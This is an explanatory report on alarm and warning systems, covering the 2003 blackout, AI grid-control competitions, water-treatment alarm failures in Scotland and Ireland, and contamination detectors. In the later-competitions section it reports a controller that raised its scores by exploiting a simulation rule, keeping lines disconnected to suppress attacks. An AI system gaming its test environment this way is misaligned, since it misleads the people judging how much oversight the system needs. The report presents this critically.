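The alarm failure did not cause the blackout by itself. Three major lines, carrying 44 to 93 per cent of their emergency limits, failed because they touched overgrown trees. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, which writes North America's grid reliability standards, rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and blames the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. Still, a notice at 14:14 that the alarms had failed would have given operators 51 minutes before the first lasting loss of a major line. They did not discuss the problem with IT staff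 until 15:42, 24 minutes before the blackout began to spread. They decided against a full restart because the grid was already precarious and they would have lost still more of their displays during it.

### Monitoring the alarms themselves

FirstEnergy's system had no way to notify operators that its alarms had failed. NERC later required one in the standard *TOP-010-1*. The British Columbia copy from WECC, the reliability body for western North America, requires each company that operates transmission lines or balances supply with demand to have "an alarm process monitor" that notifies its system operators when the alarm processor fails. Paging the IT department would therefore not be enough.

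NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) describes the requirement for an alarm processor monitor as of April 2020. The monitor can be a separate system or a program within the main one, but it must keep running if the alarm processor stalls. An earlier draft called for an "independent" monitor, and NERC removed the word for clarity.

One suitable design is a "heartbeat", a signal that the alarm processor sends at regular intervals, say every minute. The monitor warns operators when the signals stop. Without a heartbeat, operators can only infer a failure from the absence of alarms. In a control room that receives an alarm every 10 minutes on average, at random times, a quiet hour occurs by chance about once every three days. A rule that treated an hour's silence as a fault would therefore produce two or three false alarms a week. It would also take an hour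 to detect a real failure, which a heartbeat can reveal within a minute or two.

In 2003, after the restart at 15:08, diagnostic software confirmed that every expected program was running, but the alarm program was still frozen. A simple heartbeat might have missed this too, as would any monitor that checks only whether a program is running. A safer monitor would regularly feed in an artificial fault and check that the resulting test alarm reaches an operator's screen.

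Data that stop updating are a related danger. After the servers failed, the paper charts in FirstEnergy's control room kept scrolling with their pens stuck at the last valid reading. There is no sign that any operator noticed. NERC gives measurements that have not changed for a set time as an example of a data problem that companies' procedures may need to identify and show to operators.

Both safeguards also apply to AI. A predictive model that has crashed produces no warnings, and one running on stale readings may not either. But an alarm-process monitor detects only that the software has stopped, so it won't detect when an AI filter working as designed wrongly hides an important alarm.

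### A budget for the operator's attention

Once the alarms work, someone must decide which problems justify an interruption. A 2021 competition, described in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), made that decision part of the task. Entrants submitted programs that ran a simulated grid and could call for human help. These programs, which the entrants called agents, combined rules, simulation and machine learning and were not language-model agents. The organisers included researchers at RTE, the company that runs France's transmission grid.

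Each test scenario lasted up to a week and advanced in five-minute steps. An agent could redirect power by changing connections, which was cheap, or change the output of power stations, which was expensive. About once a day, a simulated opponent disconnected one line for two to eight hours. If another line then stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes, it disconnected automatically and could overload others. The scenario ended in a blackout as soon as any customer demand went unmet.

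An agent that doubted its own plan could send an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid. To prevent constant alarms, the organisers gave the operator's attention a budget:

budget after an alarm = budget − 1

budget after a step without an alarm = budget + 1.5/288, up to a maximum of 3

A day has 288 five-minute steps, so the budget recovers 1.5 units a day. An agent needs at least one unit to send an alarm, so if its budget is at zero it must wait 16 hours. This limit is about a hundred times stricter than the usual guidance of one or two control-room alarms every 10 minutes, but each of these alarms calls for the operator to study the whole situation and perhaps take over.

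An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout. The organisers reasoned that a later one would leave no time for a study and an earlier one would be too unspecific. They set the ideal lead time at 35 minutes and published this formula for a valid alarm:

score = 100 × (1 − |35 − lead time in minutes| / 25) × area factor

The area factor was 1 if the alarm identified the right area and 0.67 otherwise. A blackout without a valid alarm scored −200, and a scenario without a blackout scored 100. The alarm score made up 30 per cent of the total score, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

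The table follows an imaginary agent that starts the day with a full budget and is too quick to ask for help.

| Time | Event | Budget before | Budget after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 06:00 | Alarm about an overload, which the agent then relieves | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 08:00 | Another alarm about the same line | 2.13 | 1.13 |
| 12:00 | Alarm about a different overload, also relieved | 1.38 | 0.38 |
| 20:25 | The ideal time to warn of the coming blackout | 0.90 | No alarm possible |
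| 21:00 | Blackout | | |

The agent scores −200. It would not have had enough budget for another alarm until 22:00, an hour after the blackout. If it had skipped the repeat alarm at 08:00, it would have had 1.90 units at 20:25. A warning then would have earned 100 points, or 67 if it named the wrong area.

Under these rules, the best warning threshold depends on how much budget is left. With one unit left, a perfect warning gains 300 points (the difference between −200 and 100), but the agent cannot send another for 16 hours. Suppose a different blackout has a 5 per cent chance of occurring during those hours, and the agent would have given a perfect warning of 60 per cent of such blackouts. It should then use its last unit only if the probability of an imminent blackout is above about 3 per cent (0.05 × 0.6). With a full budget, the agent gives up almost nothing by sending an alarm, because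 the budget cannot grow and two more alarms remain. A good agent would therefore warn readily after a quiet period and become more selective as the budget shrank.

### What the best agents did

The competition drew 100 participants. The two best agents each avoided a blackout in 16 of the 24 test scenarios. The winner, entered under the name Xd_silly, sent a valid alarm before 5 of its 8 blackouts, and the runner-up, SupremaciaChina, before 4 of its 8. The winner also interrupted less often:

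| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Average attention budget | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Share of time with less than one unit | 1.5% | 10% |
| Alarm score | 51.9 | 31.2 |

The difference came largely from planning. The winner used a neural network to search for sequences of up to four actions and tested the most promising ones in simulation. It sent no alarm if a sequence was likely to relieve an overload. The runner-up looked only at the next action. Its alarms came partly from rules that checked for overloads and disconnected lines, so it reacted to nearly every overload and used up its budget faster. It also had a learned model that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be, which improved its score by a few points in validation.

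Most of the winner's alarms did not precede a blackout. The winner ran the grid for about 132 simulated days, so at 0.63 alarms a day it sent roughly 80. If each of the five valid warnings was a single alarm, about 6 per cent of its alarms were valid. Some of the others may have warned of real dangers that the agent then avoided. Interrupting an operator every day or two for a 6 per cent chance of an imminent blackout could still be worthwhile, because a blackout is so much worse than half an hour of study.

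The alarms were much worse at locating the problem. Only one of the nine valid warnings from the two agents seems to have identified the right area. This count is inferred from the published scores, most of which do not fit the printed formula. All nine scores fit closely if the deduction for bad timing grows with the square of the timing error, and eight of them then include the penalty for a wrong area. An operator who has 35 minutes to understand a grid that software has been running needs to know where to look. Marot and colleagues call the danger the "out-of-the-loop" effect, in which people must suddenly take control of a system they have stopped following closely.

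Some of the good timing was luck. In two scenarios, both agents sent their last alarm close to the ideal moment only because they then ran out of budget. They would probably have sent more otherwise. In other failures, a powerful line went down without notice and the grid collapsed before the agents could send a valid alarm. Marot and colleagues concluded that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet.

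### Why a competent agent is harder to warn about

One simple rule is to send an alarm when one line is out of service and another is overloaded. Marot and colleagues tested this rule with two agents on 24 month-long scenarios, all of which ended in a blackout. One agent took no action, and the other used simulation to search for corrective actions. They then added a second rule, which simulated the loss of each line that an opponent could attack and warned if a serious overload would follow.

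| Blackouts with a valid alarm, out of 24 | Passive agent | Active agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overload rule | 14 | 10 |
| Overload rule plus simulated line losses | 21 | 13 |

For the passive agent, an overload during a line outage is an excellent predictor of a blackout, because nobody will fix the overload. The active agent fixes many overloads, so the same rule produces false alarms that use up the alarm budget. The blackouts that remain also have more complicated causes, which the rule is less likely to catch. If an agent can relieve nine out of ten overloads, even a rule that detects overloads perfectly will be wrong nine times out of ten about whether the operator needs to step in.

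With only 24 scenarios, the gap between 14 and 10 could easily be chance, but the gap between 21 and 13 is less likely to be. Outside this experiment too, a utility that adds software to correct faults needs new rules for warning about that software's failures. The useful warning is that a line is overloaded and none of the available actions will fix it, not just that the line is overloaded. To give it, the software must estimate the limits of what it can fix.

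The competition represented the operator only as a budget that fell by one with each alarm and recovered at a fixed rate, so it did not test how people respond. Useful and useless alarms reduced the budget equally, whereas real operators respond less to a source that is often wrong. A valid alarm earned the agent points, but the blackout followed anyway. The results show that software can sometimes predict its own failure in time for a person to respond, but not that a person would have prevented the blackout.

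### Later competitions

The 2023 edition changed what agents had to predict. Artelys, a software company that took part, explains in *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) that agents had to send an alert if they might not be able to handle a line failure in the next hour. This is a fairer task because software cannot predict when lightning or an attacker will disconnect a line, but it can simulate the effects of losing one. An operator could also act on such a warning before anything fails, by changing power flows so that the grid could withstand the loss.

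The simulated grid was larger as well, with 118 substations and 186 lines. The top three agents scored as follows:

| | Running the grid | Use of renewable energy | Warning of its own failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Artelys | 61.5 | 85.1 | 61.1 |
| Second agent | 61.9 | 98.1 | 49.0 |
| Third agent | 59.4 | 90.1 | 46.6 |

The first two agents were almost equally good at running the grid, but Artelys' agent was much better at predicting when it would fail. A utility that compared them only on blackouts and costs would miss this difference. The table follows Artelys' own account, which ranks its agent first. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), ranks a rival called LJN first and Artelys second.

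The competition then became part of AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for electricity, rail and air traffic control. AI4REALNET's *AI Competitions* announced one contest for each sector in 2026. The electricity contest used a version of the 2023 grid but scored only operation (80 per cent) and low-carbon energy (20 per cent), not warnings, according to *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026).

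Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller, which uses optimisation and simulation rather than a learned decision rule, completed 189 of 208 week-long scenarios in the final test and failed in the other 19. It made 99 per cent of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds, which would leave an operator nearly all of each five-minute step. Warning someone before a failure would not have improved the controller's score under the test's rules.

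Its success also came partly from a rule of the simulation. The opponent cancelled its attack on a region if any line it could attack there was already disconnected, so the controller kept one such line disconnected in each region. In 764 local test runs, this reduced attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised the number of completed scenarios from 679 to 706. On a real grid, a disconnected line does not stop a storm from damaging another, and it leaves fewer routes for the power. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who could choose another line might exploit this weakness. A utility should therefore be careful about using success rates from such contests to decide how often an agent will need human help.

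### What control rooms actually use

Some AI tools for grid operators have moved beyond simulation, but they do different work from the competition agents.

| System | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GridOptions | Shows operators evidence for and against several remedies | Deployed in a transmission operator's control room by 2025 |
| Forecasting tool at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator | Forecasts battery charge and large flexible loads | In use in 2025 |
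| Price monitor at ERCOT | Detects anomalies in electricity market prices | In use in 2025 |
| Artelys' tool with the grid operator TenneT | Suggests network configurations for the next day | In development in 2024 |
| Competition agents | Run a grid and, in some editions, warn of their own failures | Simulation only |

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It shows operators the case for and against each option instead of giving them a single recommendation to accept or reject. This is meant to keep them from trusting the software too much or too little. It helps an operator who is already working on a problem, but it does not settle when the software should interrupt one who is not.

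The framework, which comes from the AI4REALNET project, would have software continuously monitor the AI's behaviour and let operators give feedback on the AI's help. It is only a design, and does not test whether operators respond well to warnings. Artelys considers the interface between operator and software probably the most crucial work remaining before operators can use agents like its own. A European research project described on CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research, assumes that promising AI tools remain underused because grid planners and operators are reluctant to adopt methods they cannot fully understand or trust.

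Language models are at an earlier stage. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes them as a possible source of near-real-time guidance during crises such as extreme weather, but lists weaknesses including little training data about power systems, a lack of safety guardrails and poor adaptation to physical principles. It recommends using them as supporting tools under expert oversight. Models have improved quickly since August 2025, so the report may overstate some of these weaknesses, but better models still need oversight. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers increasingly propose language-model agents for power systems and other critical engineering, but that human oversight is inadequate and there are no standard tests for the agents' trustworthiness.

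A language model could be useful in a control room without deciding when to interrupt. In 2003 the regional coordinator's staff missed alarms partly because each one identified a switch but not its line. A language model could combine such alarms with phone reports and maintenance records into one clear message, while the original alarms stay visible in case it makes a mistake. A power-flow simulator could be used to determine whether to send the message, by checking whether the grid would survive losing another line and whether any available action would help. The utility could then set the warning threshold as a number, test it against past incidents and change it without retraining the language model.

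## Why have real alarms at water works gone unanswered?

FirstEnergy's operators missed the start of the 2003 blackout because their alarms had stopped working. At several water works in Scotland and Ireland since 2019, instruments detected real faults, but staff dismissed the alarm, never received it or had switched it off. All of these alarms used fixed limits, and none of the investigations mentions a statistical model or an AI agent.

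### Why cloudy water matters

Most of the incidents involve turbidity, which is cloudiness caused by suspended particles. Instruments measure the light that the particles scatter and give the result in nephelometric turbidity units (NTU). According to the Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Drinking Water 2025*, turbidity indicates whether a works has treated its raw water well enough before disinfection. The limit at English works is 1 NTU, and 12 of 171,515 tests exceeded it in 2025.

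Particles can shield microbes from chlorine and ultraviolet light. *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that causes severe diarrhoea, largely resists chlorine anyway, so many works depend on removing it physically. They add a coagulant such as aluminium sulphate (alum), often with a polyelectrolyte that helps particles clump together. The clumps settle, and filters catch most of the rest. If a dosing pump fails, more particles, and possibly parasites, get through the filters. Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency considers the barrier against *Cryptosporidium* compromised when the turbidity of filtered water exceeds 0.2 NTU.

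### Alarms that staff explained away

On 22 November 2019, a polyelectrolyte pump failed at Scottish Water's Turret works. The standby pump should have started automatically, but a fouled flow sensor did not register the failure. Scotland's Drinking Water Quality Regulator (DWQR) reconstructed what reached the company's remote control centre:

| Time | Alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 16:57 and 16:58 | Turbidity after the settling stage | Staff assume a nuisance alarm |
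| 18:11 | The same alarm | Same assumption |
| 00:08 | Turbidity at filter 4 | An engineer logs and monitors it |
| From 00:27 | Filter 4 again, two other filters, then treated water | None |
| 01:36 | Aluminium in treated water | None |
| 01:43 | Aluminium again | The duty manager alerts the standby operator |

An operator reached the works at 02:05, just over nine hours after the first alarm. Samples contained no *Cryptosporidium*, and the water in the distribution system met every standard. DWQR concluded that the control centre's failure to respond had caused the incident, because a prompt response to the alarms would have kept the pump fault from becoming an incident.

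The first dismissal is understandable, since Turret had just sent very many repeated nuisance alarms. The later ones are harder to excuse, because the alarms were going off in the order that water flows through the works. Staff who judge each alarm separately miss how much each further alarm raises the probability of a real fault. Suppose that only 2 per cent of turbidity alarms are real, and that an alarm from another instrument is 20 times more likely during a real fault than at other times. An alarm from a second instrument then raises the probability of a real fault to 29 per cent, and one from a third raises it to 89 per cent.

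On 13 December 2020, the control centre phoned the standby operator about high and very high turbidity alarms at Ringford, another Scottish works. According to DWQR, the operator guessed that a borehole pump had caused a nuisance alarm as it started up, and decided not to attend. The control centre took this to mean that the turbidity monitor was faulty, so staff acknowledged the alarm and marked it as dealt with, which removed it from their view.

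The second explanation, a broken monitor, did more damage than the first, a pump starting up, because it could also explain any number of later alarms. Turbidity rose until the monitor's reading levelled off at 2 NTU for two hours. Turbidity was above the legal standard for eight hours and above the alarm level for 30 hours in total. More alarms reached the control centre during that time, and staff passed none of them on.

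A routine sample taken on 14 December measured 2.2 NTU, confirming that the monitor's readings had been correct. The company's public health team received the result the next day and told the operations managers, but not the control centre. On 16 December, the centre suppressed further alarms before passing one to an operator. The operator found nothing wrong on site, where no display showed the earlier readings. Staff had isolated both boreholes by the following morning. Heavy rain had affected the boreholes, and excavation at the site may have worsened the problem. The people who first reviewed the readings did not know about the excavation.

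An alarm list that keeps an acknowledged alarm visible until the reading returns to normal would have made the mistake easier to notice.

### Four alarms at Leixlip

Leixlip, near Dublin, is Ireland's second-largest water treatment plant and supplies 615,539 people. A polyelectrolyte pump failed there at 23:30 on 13 March 2019. A turbidity alarm sounded at about 01:10, but the operator on duty did not respond, and the next shift discovered the problem at 07:00. The Irish EPA's *Audit Report Leixlip 22.03.19* (2019) recommended that the plant shut down automatically if an operator failed to answer an alarm. The plant's managers set the limit at 15 minutes, but by October only the newest of its three sections had the automatic shutdown.

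At 15:00 on 21 October, debris blocked the line that carried alum to the oldest section, and only about half the required dose reached the water. Turbidity alarms followed at 18:16, 18:17, 18:22 and 19:07, according to company records that The Irish Times obtained. They appeared on the control screen and went to the operator's phone as text messages, but the operator did not respond. At 21:15, an assistant manager who had logged on remotely for an unrelated reason noticed the readings. Managers shut the section down at 22:15.

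Turbidity did not fall back below 0.2 NTU until 05:00. A sample collected over the 24 hours that included the incident was satisfactory, but water from those hours could remain in the pipes for up to three days. On the health service's advice, the company told everyone the plant supplied to boil their water.

An automatic shutdown 15 minutes after the first alarm would have stopped the section at 18:31, nearly four hours earlier. The company installed one within three days of the incident. The Irish EPA's *Leixlip Water Treatment Plant Audit 24.10.19* (2019) called the delay unacceptable and said that the operators "cannot rely on human intervention alone".

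However, a prompt response does not always prevent a boil water notice. On 3 November, after heavy rain, turbidity in the river water rose from 4.6 to 30 NTU in less than five hours. This time the operator responded to the alarms and shut down the oldest section (EPA, *Leixlip Water Treatment Plant Audit 08.11.19*, 2019). The company still issued a second notice to more than 600,000 people the next day (Irish EPA, 2019). It later installed ultraviolet disinfection at the old plant (EPA, *Leixlip UV Disinfection Audit Report*), which gives some protection against parasites even when the filters perform badly.

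### Disabled, misconfigured and untested alarms

O'Brien's Bridge, a small water works run from County Clare, supplies 973 people. In 2023 it had no continuous turbidity monitor, and inspectors found it had produced unsafe water for a year (Irish Examiner, *Clare village exposed to unsafe drinking water for 12 months*). The national water company, Uisce Éireann, then installed a turbidity monitor and chlorine alarms (The Clare Echo, *Uisce Éireann apologise to community of O'Briensbridge following EPA report*).

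At the end of December 2025, somebody disabled the turbidity alarm and its automatic shutdown at the O'Briens Bridge water works without Uisce Éireann's approval. Turbidity repeatedly rose above 1 NTU between 30 December and 19 January, according to Harrington (2026), in *O'Briens Bridge PWS Audit Report*. The alarms and shutdown on the ultraviolet unit were off too. From 15 to 18 January, the water let through too little ultraviolet light for the unit to work within its tested range, so the barrier against *Cryptosporidium* failed. Uisce Éireann noticed the turbidity only while collecting data for an audit, and notified the regulator on 12 February.

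Harrington does not establish who disabled the alarms or why. Staff may have wanted to avoid shutdowns, because the works has no storage for treated water and any shutdown cuts off the supply. The EPA's *Tullamore North 11032026* (2026) and *Daingean Audit 01052026* (2026) describe two more Irish plants without proper controls to prevent or track changes to alarm settings.

At Alligin, in Scotland, the fault was a loss of chlorine. At 14:27 on 5 August 2024, the works switched to a dosing pump that ran but delivered nothing. DWQR's *Incident Summary Alligin WTW Loss of disinfection* lists what went wrong next:

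- The works suppresses a group of alarms while it cleans its filter membranes. The suppression did not release afterwards, so the first low-chlorine alarm never reached the control centre.
- A defective switch registered a flow of chlorine, so the other pump did not take over.
- Maintenance staff had earlier lowered the chlorine levels that trigger a shutdown to 0.01 and 0.05 milligrams per litre, and nobody had reset them.
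- Another alarm did reach the control centre at 15:09, but staff assumed the works was about to shut down and suppressed it.

The works stopped at 16:10 because its tank was full, then restarted at 19:15, still without chlorine. The centre called an operator at 21:11, but that person had reached the legal limit on working hours. The next operator had a two-hour journey, and dosing was back to normal by 23:52. The stored water still contained enough chlorine for later samples to meet the standards.

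Six of the seven safeguards against this fault did not work effectively. If each safeguard had a 10 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, at least six would fail together about once in 156,000 times. More likely, several were already broken or wrongly set. Such defects can build up unnoticed because a safeguard does nothing visible until it is needed.

Regular tests can find alarm faults. On 2 August 2025, chlorine dosing stopped for 7 hours 50 minutes at Clatto, in Scotland. An airlock had stopped one pump, and the standby pump did not take over. The chlorine monitor's alarm signals were wrongly configured, so the control centre did not receive them. DWQR's *Incident Summary Clatto WTW Loss of disinfection* notes that Scottish Water had no programme for regularly testing such critical alarms. In a second failure at Clatto that November, the standby operator did not know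 how to restart the dosing system, so a working alarm would not have been enough.

### What better detection could have cured

| Works | Main reason the alarm did not protect people | Could better detection have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Turret | Staff took real alarms for nuisance alarms | Yes, with fewer nuisance alarms and a working flow sensor |
| Ringford | A misunderstanding, then an acknowledgement that hid the alarm | No, the monitor was right |
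| Leixlip | Nobody responded, and the plant kept running | Partly, with an earlier alarm for low alum flow |
| O'Brien's Bridge | Somebody disabled the alarms and shutdowns | No |
| Alligin | Wrong settings, stuck suppression and a mistaken assumption | Partly, with a working flow switch |
| Clatto, August | The alarm signal never reached the control centre | No |

None of these works needed a more advanced algorithm to detect that something was wrong. Even at Leixlip, where the system only partly detected the problem, the cause was mostly its settings. Irish Water, as the company was then called, found that an operator might have lowered the limit for the low alum flow alarm to restart the plant on an earlier occasion and then forgotten to restore it. With the right limit, an alarm could have sounded soon after 15:00, about three hours before the filtered water became too cloudy.

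A simple program without AI could have found the wrong limits at Alligin and the disabled alarms at O'Brien's Bridge by comparing every alarm setting with an approved list each night. Clatto needed a test, also possible without AI, that followed an artificial low-chlorine signal to the control centre's screen.

Automatic protection would have helped most at Leixlip, but it also needs testing. After a turbidity failure in 2023 at the West Pinchbeck works in England, the company programmed the controls to divert untreated water to waste during a shutdown. In January 2025, a faulty level sensor and an unforeseen sequence of valve movements let water through anyway, and a sample measured 1.10 NTU. The Drinking Water Inspectorate reports that the company then linked the diversion directly to the turbidity alarms.

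These cases cannot show how often operators ignore real alarms, because regulators write reports about failures and have little reason to describe cases in which an operator answered the first alarm.

### Detecting contamination with several sensors

Alarm limits on turbidity or chlorine work well for known treatment faults. Contamination that enters the pipes later is harder to detect, because a utility cannot install a separate sensor for every poison and microbe. Instead, it can monitor ordinary properties of the water, such as chlorine level, acidity, electrical conductivity and total organic carbon (a measure of carbon-based substances).

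For the Cincinnati trial, researchers added 17 contaminants to samples of the city's treated water and measured how the water's properties changed. The US EPA found that every contaminant, or a substance likely to accompany it, changed at least one property. But one toxic chemical produced a reliably measurable change only at about 30 times the concentration that could cause serious harm, a gap too large for better software to close.

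More sensors also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each of s sensors gives a false alarm with probability p, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ˢ

Cincinnati's software analysed 69 data streams. If each independently gave a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of readings, at least one would give a false alarm 6.7 per cent of the time. The sensors are not actually independent, because a change of water source moves several readings together.

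*A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025) uses that relationship. It combines pressure and flow readings into a single measure, Hotelling's T², which shows how far they depart from their usual joint pattern. For two readings x and y, measured in standard deviations from their averages and with correlation r, the formula is

T² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

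Suppose chlorine and oxidation-reduction potential, which normally rise and fall together, have a correlation of 0.9. T² measures how unusual the two readings are in combination. If both drop by two standard deviations, T² is 4.2. If chlorine drops by one standard deviation and the other reading rises by one, T² is 20. A limit of about 6 gives false alarms on 5 per cent of normal readings, so only the second case triggers a warning, even though each reading looks ordinary alone. A contaminant that moves both readings in the same direction is therefore harder to detect.

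In the paper's simulations, the usual alternatives did not achieve the intended false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Requiring two sensors to agree still gave a considerably higher rate. A standard correction that makes every sensor's alarm harder to trigger gave a much lower rate, which generally means missing more real events.

### How CANARY works

The US EPA developed the CANARY software with Sandia National Laboratories. One of its methods predicts each sensor's next reading from recent ones and compares the prediction with the measurement. Another groups past readings from several sensors into clusters and treats a new set of readings as abnormal if it is too far from every cluster (Electronics Cooling, *Software Protects Water Utilities from Terrorist Attacks and Contaminants*, 2011).

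CANARY raises an alert only after enough abnormal readings in a set period, which filters out brief spikes from air bubbles, according to *An open-source workflow for identifying hydrodynamic water quality events in rivers*. Suppose that 1 per cent of normal readings look abnormal and an alert requires 4 of the last 12. If the readings were independent, a given set of 12 would have about a 1 in 215,000 chance of causing a false alarm. But with a reading every five minutes, an alert would come at least 15 minutes after the first abnormal reading.

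CANARY also ignores changes smaller than a set threshold. Cincinnati first used the sensor manufacturers' figures, such as 0.01 milligrams per litre for chlorine. Ordinary instrument noise exceeded that and caused false alarms, so staff raised the chlorine threshold to 0.1.

### False alarms in the EPA tests

In the American EPA's comparison of five programs, CANARY's results varied widely between monitoring stations:

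| Station | False alarms per day | Simulated contaminations detected | Real anomalies detected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.16 | 73% | 2 of 4 |
| B | 0.20 | 39% | 1 of 4 |
| D | 0.38 | 65% | 0 of 3 |
| E | 0.10 | 74% | 0 of 1 |
| F | 3.56 | 86% | 1 of 1 |
| G | 0.35 | 86% | None occurred |

Overall, CANARY detected 70 per cent of the simulated events but only 4 of the 13 real anomalies. Thirteen is too few for a precise estimate, and none of the real anomalies was known contamination. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that CANARY would detect real events as often as simulated ones. The false-alarm rates may be too pessimistic, because the EPA deliberately chose difficult stations and counted as false some alerts that a utility might have found useful. Without station F, where the water varied greatly and sensors often failed, the average was about one false alarm per station every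 four days.

The Cincinnati trial recorded what happened when CANARY ran live at 15 stations. It produced 1,977 alerts between January 2008 and June 2010:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bugs or wrong settings in the detection software | 641 | 32% |
| Normal variation in the water | 620 | 31% |
| Faulty sensors or other station equipment | 358 | 18% |
| Communication failures | 261 | 13% |
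| Unusual water quality | 61 | 3% |
| Maintenance errors | 36 | 2% |

About two-thirds of the alerts therefore came from equipment, software or maintenance problems. When engineers later ran the recorded data through an improved version of CANARY, false alarms fell from 1,916 to 770, or about one per station every 17 days. Correct alerts also fell, from 61 to 39.

In the simulated contamination events that CANARY detected, contaminated water typically took 7 hours to reach a monitoring station, and the software then needed another 46 minutes to detect it. A sensor closer to the source could therefore save hours, much more than a better algorithm could.

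The detection software was also out of operation for 3,795 hours, or about 158 days. Staff sometimes accidentally clicked a button that stopped the program supplying CANARY's data. After such an interruption, CANARY needed two or three days of new readings before its output was valid again.

### From an alert to a closed supply

In Cincinnati, an alert did not automatically close anything. Staff first looked for a harmless explanation. They checked whether the treatment plant had changed the water, whether pumps or valves had switched to another source, and whether crews were repairing pipes. They also reviewed the station's maintenance log and, if necessary, inspected its instruments.

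If none of this explained the alert, they could look for supporting evidence in customer complaints, security alarms and health records. Laboratory samples could identify or help rule out a specific contaminant, as the American EPA's *Evaluation of the Sampling and Analysis Component* (2015) describes. In drills, staff needed up to 191 minutes before any laboratory confirmation. A utility may therefore supply contaminated water for hours while it waits for certainty, but acting on the first alert will usually disrupt the supply unnecessarily.

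Cincinnati's staff kept investigating alerts even though about 97 per cent of live alerts were false. By the end of the trial, they were following the response procedure for 97 per cent of alerts. Staff at Turret's control centre also received many useless alarms, but they stopped checking them. The two cases are only loosely comparable, because Cincinnati's staff knew that researchers were evaluating them. But Cincinnati's staff also had a written checklist and named roles, and could usually investigate an alert in minutes. This fits the laboratory finding that people keep responding to unreliable alarms when they can check them.

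### What newer AI detectors achieve

Much of the recent research still uses simulated networks. *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) tests a method that detects events and then identifies their type, using 29 pressure sensors in a virtual town. The method performs strongly, but the researchers know exactly when each simulated event begins, and a virtual network is more predictable than a real one.

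Contamination-detection models often perform worse in real operation, according to *Pathway-driven assessment of wastewater contamination in drinking water systems*, a 2026 review. Real systems vary more than test conditions, and the models rely on indirect signs that can have other causes. The review reports accuracies of 70 to 90 per cent for one common type of machine-learning classifier. Such figures are of little use in judging an alarm for rare events, because even a detector that never warns would have high accuracy.

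Some newer work does use real readings. *Research on water quality monitoring and abnormal early warning* combines several machine-learning models to predict water quality, then uses expert knowledge to separate real anomalies from false ones. On data from stations along China's South-to-North Water Diversion Project, this method detected the real anomalies well and excluded the false ones. The result supports using AI to filter out sensor faults, which caused many of Cincinnati's alerts. It is weaker evidence that AI can detect contamination, because an anomaly in the data may not be a danger to health.

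In the clearest field test, *Detectability of controlled leaks in an Andean water transmission main* (November 2026), researchers created leaks in a working pipeline and tried several statistical methods for detecting sudden changes. At more sensitive settings, every method found more leaks but also gave more false alarms. The paper cites studies in which machine learning reduced false alarms on real networks that had many labelled examples to learn from. Utilities can collect such examples for leaks and burst pipes, which are common, but they have very few for serious contamination, so developers must still rely on simulated events.

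A year-long silent run, like the hospital test at Mass General Brigham, would show a utility how often a new detector is out of service and what share of ordinary anomalies it finds. The run would probably not measure the detector's sensitivity to contamination, because most utilities would have none that year.

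## Who should be told first, and what if nobody responds?

At several of the water works, hours passed after a real alarm before anyone else heard about it. A monitoring system therefore needs a suitable first recipient and an escalation path if that person does not respond.

### Four tests for a first recipient

A suitable first recipient has the power to act, knows enough to judge the warning, can respond within the lead time and has no stake in dismissing it. Hardly anyone passes all four tests. On a hospital ward, the candidates compare roughly as follows:

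| | Power to act | Knowledge | Availability | Reason to dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurse | Can examine the patient and call for help, but seldom prescribe | Sees how the patient looks today | Close by, but busy with other patients | Every alert adds work |
| Treating doctor | Can change the treatment | Knows the diagnosis and the plan | Often elsewhere or asleep | The alert may point to an earlier mistake |
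| Remote nurse | Can only contact others | Sees the record but not the patient | Watching is the whole job | Little |
| Response team | Can start emergency treatment | Expert in emergencies, new to the patient | On duty, but shared by many wards | Little, unless calls pile up |

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case in which a nurse recognized that a treatment was dangerous but lacked the authority to order another. An AI system at a Nevada hospital, probably a predictive model, flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure for sepsis, so a charge nurse ordered intravenous fluids. Adam Hart, the nurse who examined her, saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He refused to give the fluids because her kidneys could not clear so much and it might end up in her lungs. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure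 instead.

The person who knows most about a problem is often unavailable. The engineer who designed a dosing system may be the best judge of a strange chlorine reading, but at three in the morning only the standby operator will answer the phone. That operator may have to drive an hour to the works, which gives them a reason to prefer a harmless explanation.

When these conflicts arise, the AI should usually consider lead time first, because an expert who responds after the harm is no use. Among those who can respond in time, power to act generally matters more than knowledge. An operator can phone an expert for advice, but an expert would still have to find an operator to close a valve. In 2003, the automatic pages went to FirstEnergy's IT staff, who could restart a server but not relieve an overloaded line.

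### Bedside staff, remote nurses or a response team?

Hospitals have tried three arrangements. None of the studies below randomly assigned the same alerts to different recipients, so comparisons between them are indirect.

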